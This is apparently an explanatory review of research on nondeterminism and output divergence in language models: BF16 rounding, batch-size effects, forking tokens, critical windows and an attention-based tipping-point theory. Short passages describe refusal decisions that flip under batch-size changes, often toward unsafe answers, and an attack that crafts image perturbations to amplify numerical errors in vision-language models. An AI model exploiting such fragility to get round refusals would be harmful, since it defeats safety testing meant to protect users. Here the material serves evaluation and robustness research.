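Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits. Just above 1, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the consequence by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders:

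- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

With 32-bit numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits, both orders give the same result here, but other sums still depend on the order.

Most numbers inside a language model come from sums of many products. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, often split such a sum into parts and add the subtotals. The split can depend on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, the number of prompts processed together.

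*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces differences between runs to changes in batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. People often attribute these differences to the unpredictable order in which parts of a chip finish their work, but the company found that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data always gives the same result.

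The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times and got 80 different responses. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 runs. After that, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

A larger batch does not necessarily cause a larger change. In a small test with one prompt, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the output changed in a batch of 8 identical prompts but not in batches of 32 or 128.

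### From the last digit to a different token

A GPU does most of its arithmetic in 32 bits but rounds the results to 16 bits between steps of the calculation. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the error to this rounding. They tested this by running models in 32 bits and shortening only the numbers passed between steps. The more digits they kept, the fewer answers changed.

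This rounding alone can't make two machines' results differ, because identical 32-bit results round to the same 16-bit number. Adding in a different order creates the first difference, and the rounding can enlarge it. If one machine gets 1.0039061 and another gets 1.0039064, BF16 rounds the first to 1 and the second to 1.0078.

Zhu and colleagues found that the error then grows roughly exponentially through the layers. But it does not seem to build up from one token to the next. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the vectors that a model stores for earlier tokens with those from a repeatable reference run. The difference stayed flat until the first token that differed, then jumped to at least 12 times its earlier level. A small margin, however, often gave warning of the change.

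In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first two probabilities correspond to a logit difference of 0.125. As Khan and Kumar R point out, adjacent BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. A single rounding step can therefore close a gap of this size.

Rounding can also create exact ties between the top two logits. In Khan and Kumar R's experiment, these ties occurred at only 1.5% of all positions but at 39.2% of the divergences. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) found exact ties at 25 of 47 points of divergence in a different 16-bit format.

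### Tiny changes along chosen directions

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, controlled the size of the perturbation directly. They added tiny changes to the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, mostly using 32-bit numbers. For an input x and a change of size ε in direction v, they measured

D = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

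Here f is the final vector, from which the model calculates its logits. With exact arithmetic, D would approach the model's true slope in direction v as ε shrinks. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the slopes in Llama ranged from almost zero to 615, depending on the direction.

The results fell into three regimes:

- **No change.** Below a size of roughly 10⁻¹⁰, rounding removes the perturbation completely and the final vector stays identical.
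- **Erratic change.** Slightly larger perturbations survive and alter the rounding in later calculations. The output then moves by similar amounts in all directions, even those with a true slope near zero.
- **Ordinary response.** At a size of 0.1, the output moves most in the directions with the steepest slopes, as theory predicts.

The same pattern appeared at larger perturbations with BF16 and at smaller ones with 64-bit numbers. The flat stretches in the first regime come from rounding and are far narrower than activation plateaus.

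Islam and colleagues then changed the input in many tiny steps and divided the change in output at each step by the size of the step. For Llama, they used 100 prompts from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, and 100 from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. For GPT-OSS, they used 10 from each.

| Model and prompts | Median sensitivity | Mean sensitivity | Largest movement of the output |
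|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0 | 8,840,000 | 0.0146 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 3,780,000 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-OSS, TruthfulQA | 0 | 263,000 | 0.0003 |
| GPT-OSS, AdvBench | 0 | 676,000 | 0.0003 |

The huge means come from dividing rare, small jumps by extremely small steps. Suppose an experimenter takes 1,000 steps of 10⁻¹³ each, and the output jumps by 0.0001 at one of them and stays constant at the rest. The sensitivity at the jump is one billion, the median is 0 and the mean is one million, even though the output has moved by only 0.0001 in total. With steps a tenth as large, the same jump would give a sensitivity of ten billion.

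These movements were also typically too small to change which token the model chose. The average margin was between 0.5 and 1, and the reported minimum was never below 0.5.

Another test suggests that the underlying function is much less erratic than its rounded version. Islam and colleagues measured a sensitivity above 900 in a direction with a true slope of 615. When they averaged the measurement over 100 slightly different inputs, the rounding errors largely canceled out and the estimate fell to about 600.

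They describe the erratic regime as chaos and suggest that it explains failures in systems of cooperating AI agents. They did not test any such systems, and their main measurements show small changes in a vector, not in text.

### How often real text comes close to a tie

Islam and colleagues tested whether tiny changes to the input could affect the choice of token. They started with "The capital of France is", which normally has a clear favorite for the next token, and adjusted the input vectors until the top two logits were almost equal. They then varied the input along two directions at once, by up to 0.00000001 each way, on a grid with 200 steps per side.

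In the three planes tested, 15% to 16% of pairs of neighboring grid cells produced different tokens. A single straight boundary would separate fewer than 1% of the pairs. One plane contained 866 disconnected regions, so rounding alone can turn a boundary into a fine mixture of outcomes. This makes it more plausible that rounding contributed to the mixture of lions and mountains in the image experiment.

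But the result describes what happens at a tie, which the researchers had to create. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured margins at 2.6 million positions in text that three models generated. About 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1, and about 1 in 10,000 had a margin below 0.001. For small margins, the share of positions below a given margin was roughly proportional to that margin.

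The median change in the margin between types of GPU was 0.063 in BF16 but only about 0.00002 with 32-bit calculation. Rounding can change the output only where the margin is smaller than this change. That happens at around 1 position in 200 for BF16 and a few in a million for 32-bit calculation.

Rounding is as likely to increase the leading token's margin as to reduce it. If a share ρ of positions lies within each unit of margin near zero, and rounding typically shifts the margin by δ, the chance of a different token at any position is therefore about

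p = ρδ/2

The chance of at least one different token in a text of L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. The table uses ρ = 0.1, which is within the range that Cooper and colleagues found.

| Calculation | Chance per token | Chance in 100 tokens | Chance in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.3% | 27% | 96% |
| 32-bit | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

An event that is rare at each token thus becomes almost certain in a long text. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each test produced different text on at least two of the three types of GPU. With 32-bit calculation, at most 0.51% did.

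Some apparent hardware effects come from changes in the prompt. Llama-3.2's standard prompt includes the current date, so when Cooper and colleagues' runs extended over two days, the change of date alone made outputs differ for up to 37.6% of prompts.

### From a different word to a different answer

A different token often has little effect on the rest of the text. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two-thirds of the texts that diverged from the original later shared a run of eight tokens with it. Khan and Kumar R compared short outputs and found that the final answer also rarely changed.

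Longer reasoning gives rounding errors more chances to change the output. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, over 90% of answers on a set of math problems diverged across the setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit calculation.

The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 math competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. But that test has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 points. On the larger set of math problems, where over 90% of the answers diverged, the standard deviation was only 1.04 points.

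Zhu and colleagues counted changes in individual answers to 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions. In BF16, 8% to 17% of the answers from five models differed from those in a 32-bit reference run. Two BF16 machines might disagree less often with each other, since they share some of the same rounding. Zhu and colleagues also inspected answers that changed even at fairly high precision, and many came from questions on which the model wavered between options.

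An attacker might be able to make rounding errors change the output more often. In *Induced Numerical Instability*, Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026) optimized small changes to images to enlarge numerical errors. These changes made vision-language models much worse at describing the images and answering questions about them.

### More precise or more repeatable arithmetic

One remedy is to make the errors smaller. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores a model's weights in 16 bits but converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than storing everything in 32 bits, but the calculations are still slow.

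Zhu and colleagues developed a faster method called HEAL. For matrix multiplications, it splits a 32-bit number into two 16-bit numbers, one for the leading digits and one for most of the remainder, so that GPUs can use their fast 16-bit circuits. A basic version keeps the residual stream in 32 bits and multiplies in a 16-bit format more precise than BF16. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, with speeds measured on an NVIDIA H100.

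| Method | Answers that differed from the reference | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8.03% | 42 ms |
| Basic HEAL | 1.36% | 48 ms |
| Full HEAL | 0.07% | 92 ms |
| 32-bit calculation with LayerCast | 0.01% | 547 ms |

The basic version prevents most of the changes and takes about 14% more time. The full version prevents nearly all of them but takes more than twice as long as BF16.

Greater precision can't guarantee identical text, because some margins will always be smaller than the remaining error. Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of addition in the model's largest matrix calculations, which gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU. In one test of 381,426 tokens, a single token still differed because they had not fixed the order of addition in an attention step. Their method was 1.2 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast.

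Thinking Machines made the order in which numbers are added independent of batch size, and all 1,000 texts the model then generated about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

Chu and colleagues reduced the computation needed by recalculating only tokens whose top candidates were nearly tied. In their tests, this made the output repeatable and required recalculating 19% of tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 15% in Qwen2.5-14B. A reasoning model with more near ties needed 50% of its tokens recalculated.

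### Safety tests on a particular setup

Rounding can also change whether a model refuses a prompt, though the best evidence suggests that it rarely does. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts at different batch sizes on three small models. The result changed on 0.51% of the safety prompts, according to an automatic scorer. Kadadekar reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand and judged 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16% over all the prompts.

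In a larger comparison of 15 models, the rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% under automatic scoring. Changes from complying to refusing outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. In a separate experiment that varied the other prompts in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were toward unsafe answers, so rounding doesn't consistently make answers safer or less safe.

Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had seemed to change. Twenty-two of them, all on safety prompts, changed again with standard software, but none changed with calculations that do not depend on batch size.

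The result of a safety test therefore applies only to the combination of hardware, software and batch size on which it was run. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals on the exact setup that users will get. Testing at several batch sizes can also help find fragile models, because models whose text changed more often also tended to have more changes in refusals, with a correlation of 0.91.

Repeatable arithmetic makes a test result reproducible, but the model can still be close to a boundary between two outputs. Suppose the logit for the first word of a refusal is only 0.01 higher than the logit for the first word of a harmful answer. With repeatable arithmetic, the model will refuse that exact prompt every time, in testing and in use. But an extra space in the prompt could shift the logits enough to reverse their order, and the model would then give the harmful answer every time.

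## One sampled token that decides between a true and a false answer

At a temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce a true answer on one run and a false one on the next, even if the arithmetic is identical. The runs differ only in the random numbers used to draw the tokens, and sometimes a single draw largely determines whether the answer is true.

### Finding the token that matters

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, called such a token a *forking token* and developed a way to find it. They took a complete answer and went back to each position in it. There they tried every token with a probability of at least 5%, had the model finish the text 30 times after each one, and recorded the final answers. The share of runs from position t that end in a particular answer is

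oₜ = Σ p(w) · oₜ(w)

Here p(w) is the probability of token w at that position, oₜ(w) is the share of runs continuing from w that end in the answer, and the sum is over the tokens tried.

Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount and someone asks a model for the original price. The right answer is $50, but the model might add 20% to $40 and get $48.

| Text so far (invented figures) | Runs that end in $50 |
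|---|---|
| "To" | 59% |
| "To find the original price, we" | 59% |
| "To find the original price, we divide" | 95% |
| "To find the original price, we add" | 5% |

After "we", the model gives "divide" a probability of 60% and "add" 40%. The answer is $50 in 95% of runs that continue with "divide" and 5% of runs that continue with "add", so it is $50 in 59% of runs overall (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59). An earlier choice between "find" and "get" could be just as uncertain without being a fork, if 59% of runs end in $50 after either word.

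The averaging also limits where forks can occur. If a share q of runs would end in the right answer, and the next token has probability p, the share after that token is at least (q − (1 − p))/p. For q = 0.59 and p = 0.9, this minimum is 0.54. A token that was almost certain to come next therefore can't change the share much, so a large shift can occur only where other tokens also had a substantial probability.

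Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. For a question about an American actress born on June 19, 1972, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34. There the original text named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year, and almost every run from that point ended with Mia Sara. Using a statistical test, the researchers found at least one abrupt shift in 43% of general-knowledge questions and 27% to 32% of the questions in three other sets, but in none of the questions about coin flips.

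With only 30 runs, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so some apparent shifts could be due to chance. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 100 questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, using 200 runs per option. Most of the fluctuation shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, as expected from random sampling. Long flat stretches remained, separated by a few sharp changes. Forks are therefore real, but a model's answer is not sensitive to every token. The test of the largest forks, where the distribution of answers shifted by more than 20 points between neighboring positions, used only 21 questions.

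### A right answer split between spellings

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but it can make a model consistently wrong on a question that it would sometimes answer correctly with sampling. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 24%, "C" 13% and "St" 12%. Each of these tokens could begin an accepted name for the cathedral, and their probabilities added up to about half. But the most likely token was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 31%. Greedy decoding would choose "Mos" every time, while random draws at temperature 1 would begin correctly about half the time.

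Yeom and colleagues tested nine models trained to follow instructions, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the false short answers, tokens that could begin the right answer had a combined probability of at least 20%. The share was higher in larger models.

These figures overstate how often the model came close to giving the right answer. In about 80% of these cases, the model chose the correct answer's first token but continued differently, as in "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that "Adam Smith" was a likely answer. The clearer cases, in which the model chose a wrong first token over the correct one, made up 3% to 10% of false answers.

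The most uncertain token is also usually not the one that decides whether the answer is true. In 500 full-sentence answers, the two were the same only 20% of the time.

### How much text it takes to settle an outcome

Researchers had already studied critical windows in image generation, the short periods when denoising settles a feature of the picture. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) proves a result about these windows that covers both images and text. Cutting tokens off the end of a finished answer plays the same role for text as adding noise to a finished picture does for images.

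Suppose a model writes stories, some of which are about pets, and some of the pet stories are about cats. An experimenter takes a cat story, removes the last t tokens and has the model write a new ending. The proof compares the results using the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between an outcome's probabilities under two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

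The result requires two conditions:

- The shortened cat stories look almost the same as shortened pet stories in general, with a distance of at most ε.
- The shortened pet stories still look clearly different from all other shortened stories, with a distance of at least 1 − ε².

The distance between the rewritten cat stories and the model's ordinary pet stories is then at most

ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

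where W is the ratio of other stories to pet stories in the model's normal output. If ε = 0.05 and half of all stories are about pets, the bound is 0.085. The new endings thus give nearly the usual mix of pet stories. At this point the text has settled that the story will be about a pet, but not which one.

The proof adds two possible sources of error. The first term of the bound covers the error from replacing the shortened cat stories with shortened pet stories. This replacement changes the starting texts by at most ε, and applying the same rewriting procedure to both can't increase that difference. The second term bounds the chance that a shortened pet story turns into some other kind of story, which is small because few other stories begin the same way.

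A critical window is the stretch of text over which the outcome becomes settled. In the shirt example, it is one token long. The theorem does not require windows to be short, and Li and colleagues note that sometimes no number of removed tokens satisfies both conditions.

One of their examples shows how gradual the change can be. They model solving a math problem as a series of steps that each help or hurt. A strong approach takes a helpful step with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. Their formula guarantees the two are distinguishable after ln(2/ε²)/(2Δ²) steps. With ε = 0.01, that is about 500 steps for Δ = 0.1 and about 120 for Δ = 0.2. Because this number doesn't grow with the length of the answer, the window is a small part of a very long answer, but no single step decides the outcome.

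Li and colleagues looked for windows in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For 400 questions from each of seven tests, they cut the model's answer at a series of points and generated 100 new endings from each. They counted a window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between neighboring cuts. On a set of competition math problems, windows appeared in 42% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 30% from Phi-3 and 17% from Qwen2.5. Neighboring cuts could be many tokens apart, so these figures don't show how often a single token decided the answer.

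Answers with windows were less accurate in every model and test. For Llama, the difference ranged from 15 to 73 percentage points. Li and colleagues connect the windows to mistakes in reasoning, but the definition alone would produce some of this difference. If a model answers a question correctly on 80% of runs, a run that ends correctly starts with an 80% chance of reaching its own answer, and that chance can rise by more than 50 points only if it first falls below 50%. A run that ends incorrectly starts at 20%, so its chance can rise that much without falling first. Comparing right and wrong answers that were equally likely at the start would remove this bias.

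### True and false answers to the same prompt

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) argues that a false answer acts as an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Akarlar gave 61 prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and generated 20 continuations of each at a temperature of 0.7. A program labeled the continuations true, false or unclear by searching for expected words. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were true and at least two were false.

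| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Both true and false continuations |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 14 | 12 |
| Invented subject | 22 | 8 |
| Factual | 14 | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 |
| Common misconception | 3 | 1 |
| Several reasoning steps | 4 | 0 |

For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the right answer, Naypyidaw, in 3 runs and with a wrong one in 17. A prompt that began "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," led to 10 continuations labeled true and 10 labeled false. Akarlar calls such prompts bifurcating, but they don't show a bifurcation in the sense used for dynamical systems, because no parameter changes between runs and chance determines the outcome of each one.

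Akarlar then used activation patching on eight of these prompts, with three trials each. In each trial, Akarlar took a run with one outcome and, just after the first generated token, replaced its residual stream at one layer with the vector from a run with the other outcome. The model then continued generating.

Patching a true run with a vector from a false one made the output false in 54% to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. Patching in the other direction made a false run true in only 4% to 33.3%. Patching several tokens in a row raised the success rate for correcting false runs, from 12.5% with one token to 33.3% with four. Akarlar interprets the difference between the two directions as evidence that false answers have a large, stable basin.

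### Does the experiment show an attractor?

Part of the evidence follows from the experiment's design. Akarlar reports that true and false runs have identical probabilities for the first token and very different ones for the second. The first-token probabilities must be identical because both kinds of run begin with the same prompt and the same calculation. The difference at the second token is unsurprising, since the runs by then contain different first tokens. Two groups of runs chosen at random could also differ at that point, and Akarlar does not report such a comparison.

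The difference between spoiling and repairing also has a simpler explanation. The table shows how patched runs ended, averaged across all 28 layers from Akarlar's results for each layer.

| Outcome after patching | Originally false runs | Originally true runs |
|---|---|---|
| True | 16% | 15% |
| Unclear | 17% | 17% |
| False | 67% | 68% |

The outcomes are almost the same in both directions. Patching seems to have had about the same effect as starting again, and only 10.4% of new, unpatched runs from these prompts were true. If true and false runs had been in separate basins, more of the originally true runs should have stayed true after patching.

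Akarlar could have tested this explanation with a control experiment, but ran controls only for repairs. In those controls, patching made a false run true 12.5% of the time, whether the vector came from a true run on a different prompt or from another false run on the same prompt. An equivalent control for spoiling would patch a true run with a vector from another true run or from an unrelated prompt. If that also made most outputs false, the 87.5% spoiling rate would show only that disturbing a true run tends to make its output false.

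Spoiling a behavior can be easier than repairing it, even without attractors. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a behavior that requires two parts of a model to work together. Damaging either part stops the behavior, but if both are damaged, restoring only one does not bring it back. They warn that the two directions of patching test different things and are not symmetric.

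The highest figures are also weak evidence that particular layers matter. Each comes from 24 trials on only eight prompts. The best repair rate was significantly higher than without patching (p = 0.025), but not significantly higher than with vectors from unrelated prompts (p = 0.056). Akarlar did not correct for testing 28 layers. If every layer had the average repair rate and the trials were independent, the best of 28 would reach 33.3% by chance slightly more than half the time. The same is true of the 87.5% spoiling rate.

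Akarlar's repeated measurements varied widely too. The spoiling rate at layer 20 was 87.5% at first, but 58.3% when Akarlar measured it again in the experiment with several tokens. Three measurements of the repair rate at the same layer and token gave 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%.

*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) offers somewhat better evidence that an answer becomes harder to change after a fork. When asked about the profit or loss on a book, Llama 3.2 3B wrote "loss" at token 114, which led to a wrong answer. Adding a steering vector for the right answer often worked before this token but almost never after it.

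This detailed result comes from a single question, and the steering may have failed because the text already contained the word "loss". An experimenter could test for an attractor by making equally small changes to the internal vectors of true and false runs, without changing the text, and measuring whether each run returns to its earlier course.

### Predicting errors before the first token

Akarlar also trained a linear probe to predict how often each prompt would lead to a false answer. The probe used only the residual stream at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. At layer 15, its predictions for prompts left out of training correlated with the measured rates at 0.776.

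Much of this correlation probably comes from differences between categories of prompt. The correlation was −0.05 among prompts about invented subjects and −0.20 among prompts with false premises. Among factual prompts it was 0.45, which was not statistically significant. The category label alone predicts the rate better than the probe does. Predicting each prompt's rate from the average of the other prompts in its category gives a correlation of about 0.84, calculated from Akarlar's published counts.

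A low rate of false answers also doesn't mean the model gave true ones, because for several factual prompts the labeling program marked at least 17 of the 20 continuations as unclear.

Larger experiments provide stronger evidence that a model's state before the first token contains information about coming errors. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used trivia questions to train probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted whether the models would correctly answer other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. A probe that only recognized the style of one set of questions would probably not transfer in this way.

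*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for programming. The paper's probe predicted whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 tasks would pass the tests, with an AUC of 0.881. The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would give 0.5. Predicting from prompt length alone gave 0.657.

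*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) found that attention probes, which can combine information from several tokens, generally predicted errors better than linear probes. The advantage disappeared for questions with one-token answers.

Akarlar's probes reached an AUC of up to 0.94 when identifying prompts that usually lead to false answers, but only 0.67 to 0.78 when identifying prompts near a fork, which lead to both true and false answers.

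Partway through a response, a model's internal state can also reveal how likely each final answer is. Zur and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the distribution of final answers from Llama's internal vectors on ten math questions. Its error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.11. A probe given another model's vectors for the same text had an error of 0.19, so Llama's own vectors were more informative about its later answers.

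Even a perfect probe of the model's state before the first token could predict only these probabilities, not the outcome of a particular draw. If the true chance of a false answer to the Amazon prompt is 50%, as the 20 runs suggest, the probe's predictions for individual runs would be right half the time at best. For the Myanmar prompt, always predicting a false answer would be right about 85% of the time.

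## A formula for when a language model's output will turn bad

Random draws cannot explain every switch from good output to bad, because a model sometimes makes this switch under greedy decoding too. Since April 2025, two physicists at George Washington University have been developing a theory of such switches. They propose that the text a model has already generated pushes it across a boundary, and that the prompt and the model's weights determine when this happens. If they are right, one could calculate how much acceptable text a model will produce before its first bad output.

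The theory starts from a single *attention head*, one of the units in each layer that mix information between positions in the text. *Capturing AI's Attention* (Huo and Johnson, 2025) describes a head with a vocabulary of four words, THEY, ARE, GOOD and EVIL, each represented by a vector of three numbers. After the prompt "THEY ARE", the head chose GOOD or EVIL depending on which side of a flat boundary the vector for EVIL lay. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025), published three weeks later, gives a formula for the number of good words before the first bad one.

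Their later papers call the acceptable output B and the undesirable output D. Each can be a single word or the average of a group of phrases. The experimenter assigns these labels, and the mathematics would work equally well for a switch from bad output to good.

### One attention head, step by step

The formula depends on dot products. To calculate the dot product of two vectors, one multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results. It is larger when the vectors are longer or point in more similar directions.

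In its simplest form, the head chooses the next output in four steps:

1. It calculates the dot product of the last vector in the text with every vector so far.
2. A softmax turns these dot products into weights that add up to 1.
3. The head uses the weights to calculate an average of all the vectors, called c.
4. The next output is B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with c.

Suppose the text consists of a prompt A followed by n copies of B. The last vector is then B, so the weight on the prompt is proportional to exp(A·B) and the weight on each copy of B is proportional to exp(B·B). The average is

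c = [exp(A·B) A + n exp(B·B) B] / [exp(A·B) + n exp(B·B)]

D wins when c·(D − B) is positive. The denominator is always positive, so the condition becomes

n exp(B·B) B·(D − B) > exp(A·B) A·(B − D)

If B·(D − B) is positive, dividing by it gives the critical number of copies:

n* = [A·(B − D) / B·(D − B)] × exp(A·B − B·B)

Rounding n* up gives the number of B outputs before the first D. To calculate n* for a prompt with several vectors, Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, add up exp(P·B) P·(B − D) over every prompt vector P and divide the total by exp(B·B) B·(D − B).

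For example, if A = (0.5, −0.45), B = (1, 0) and D = (1.1, 1), the dot products are A·B = 0.5, A·D = 0.1, B·B = 1 and B·D = 1.1. The formula gives n* = (0.4/0.1) × exp(−0.5) = 2.43, so the head produces B three times and then D.

| Copies of B so far | Weight on the prompt | Score of B | Score of D | Chance of D at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 40.1% |
| 1 | 38% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 47.8% |
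| 2 | 23% | 0.88 | 0.87 | 49.6% |
| 3 | 17% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 50.4% |

Each new B makes the average more like B, which eventually favors D because B·D is larger than B·B. B·D can be larger only if D is a longer vector than B, so a delayed switch could never happen if all the vectors had the same length.

Johnson and Huo attribute the switch to attention spreading so thin that it "suddenly snaps". In the example, though, both scores change gradually, and D leads by only 0.016 at the switch. Greedy decoding makes the output change completely, as it does in any near tie. With longer vectors, the chance of D would rise more steeply even under random sampling.

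### Immediate, delayed or absent

Two comparisons determine which kind of switch the theory predicts:

- **Immediate.** If A·D is larger than A·B, the first output is already D. In the example, this happens if A is (0.5, 0.45).
- **Delayed.** If A·B is larger than A·D, and B·D is larger than B·B, the output starts as B and later switches to D.
- **Absent.** If A·B is larger than A·D, but B·D is smaller than B·B, the output stays at B. This happens if D is (0.9, 1) and A has its original value.

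The delay is very sensitive to the vectors. Changing D from (1.1, 1) to (1.01, 1) increases the delay from 3 copies of B to 27, and at (1, 1) the switch never happens. Doubling the length of all three original vectors reduces the delay from 3 copies to 1. Predicting the exact delay therefore requires very accurate vectors, but the signs of two differences are enough to predict the kind of switch.

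The prompt also affects when the output switches. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, give an example in which extra material C appears twice in the prompt. The formula predicts a switch after one B if C leans toward D, and after four if C points the opposite way.

Johnson and Huo used the same reasoning to argue that being polite to a chatbot has a negligible effect on the timing. Their conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that the vectors for words such as "please" are almost perpendicular to both B and D, and so contribute almost nothing to the formula. But their August 2025 paper gives politeness as an example of material that is not perpendicular, where it adds a second switch.

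### From one head to many layers

A real model has many layers, and each adds its result to the residual stream. The February 2026 paper states a condition for this case. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, July 2026) derives it for any number of layers and the three groups A, B and D.

If each layer uses the simple kind of attention described above, the last vector is always a mixture of A and B. Let w be the prompt's share of the mixture. The output switches when

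w A·(D − B) + (1 − w) B·(D − B) = 0

which gives a critical share of

w* = B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)]

In the example, the threshold w* is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The prompt's weight in the table falls below 20% at the third copy of B, when the switch occurs. The threshold is the same for any number of layers, but the number of layers affects how quickly the prompt's weight falls toward it.

The one-head formula is the special case of a single layer that discards its old vector. Keeping the old vector cuts the prompt's share after one B from 38% to 19%, so in the example D appears after one B instead of three. More layers mix some of the prompt back in and delay the switch. In Huo and Johnson's simulations, about five layers were enough to determine the timing in stacks of up to 20 layers.

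Only A, B and D come from measurements of real models. To calculate w, the theory assumes one attention head per layer, ignores word order, leaves out normalization and the feedforward blocks, and replaces the learned matrices with identity matrices. To make approximate predictions for real models, the February paper uses the one-head formula but divides the dot products inside the exponentials by a constant that depends on the size of the attention heads.

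Leaving out the feedforward blocks could be a serious flaw, because Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the activation plateaus in GPT-2 Large depend on them. Huo and Johnson respond that GPT-2 still switches to repeated output when they remove these blocks and the normalization, though the wording and timing can change. Attention can therefore produce a switch by itself, but it may not be what causes the switches in a complete model.

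### Eighteen tests on small models

For the February paper, Johnson and Huo tested two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-2, EleutherAI's Pythia and Meta's OPT. The six models had 124 to 410 million parameters. They asked each model "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?", which gave 18 combinations of model and prompt. They used a question about the capital of France as a control. The models generated 300 tokens with greedy decoding.

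For each question, they constructed B and D from six acceptable phrases and six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". They ran each phrase through the model, averaged its vectors at the second-to-last layer, and then averaged the results within each set of six. A was the average vector for the question plus the first generated token.

They checked the output in two ways. They recorded when the average vector of the text so far first had at least as large a dot product with D as with B. They also had Claude label each generated sentence as acceptable or undesirable, and people who labeled the same sentences agreed with Claude every time.

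In 16 of the 18 cases, the two checks agreed on whether undesirable output appeared. Both exceptions involved negation. A sentence such as "The Earth is not flat" is correct, but its vectors are close to those of "The Earth is flat".

After Johnson and Huo excluded two cases near the boundary, the formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 15 of the remaining 16. Over all 18 cases, they count 16 correct predictions, compared with 13 for a rule that always predicts an immediate switch.

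### What the 18 cases can show

The first check is partly circular. The formula predicts an immediate switch if the vector for the question plus one generated token has at least as large a dot product with D as with B. The check uses the same vector and the same condition to record an immediate switch, so the two must agree whenever the formula predicts one, whatever the model writes.

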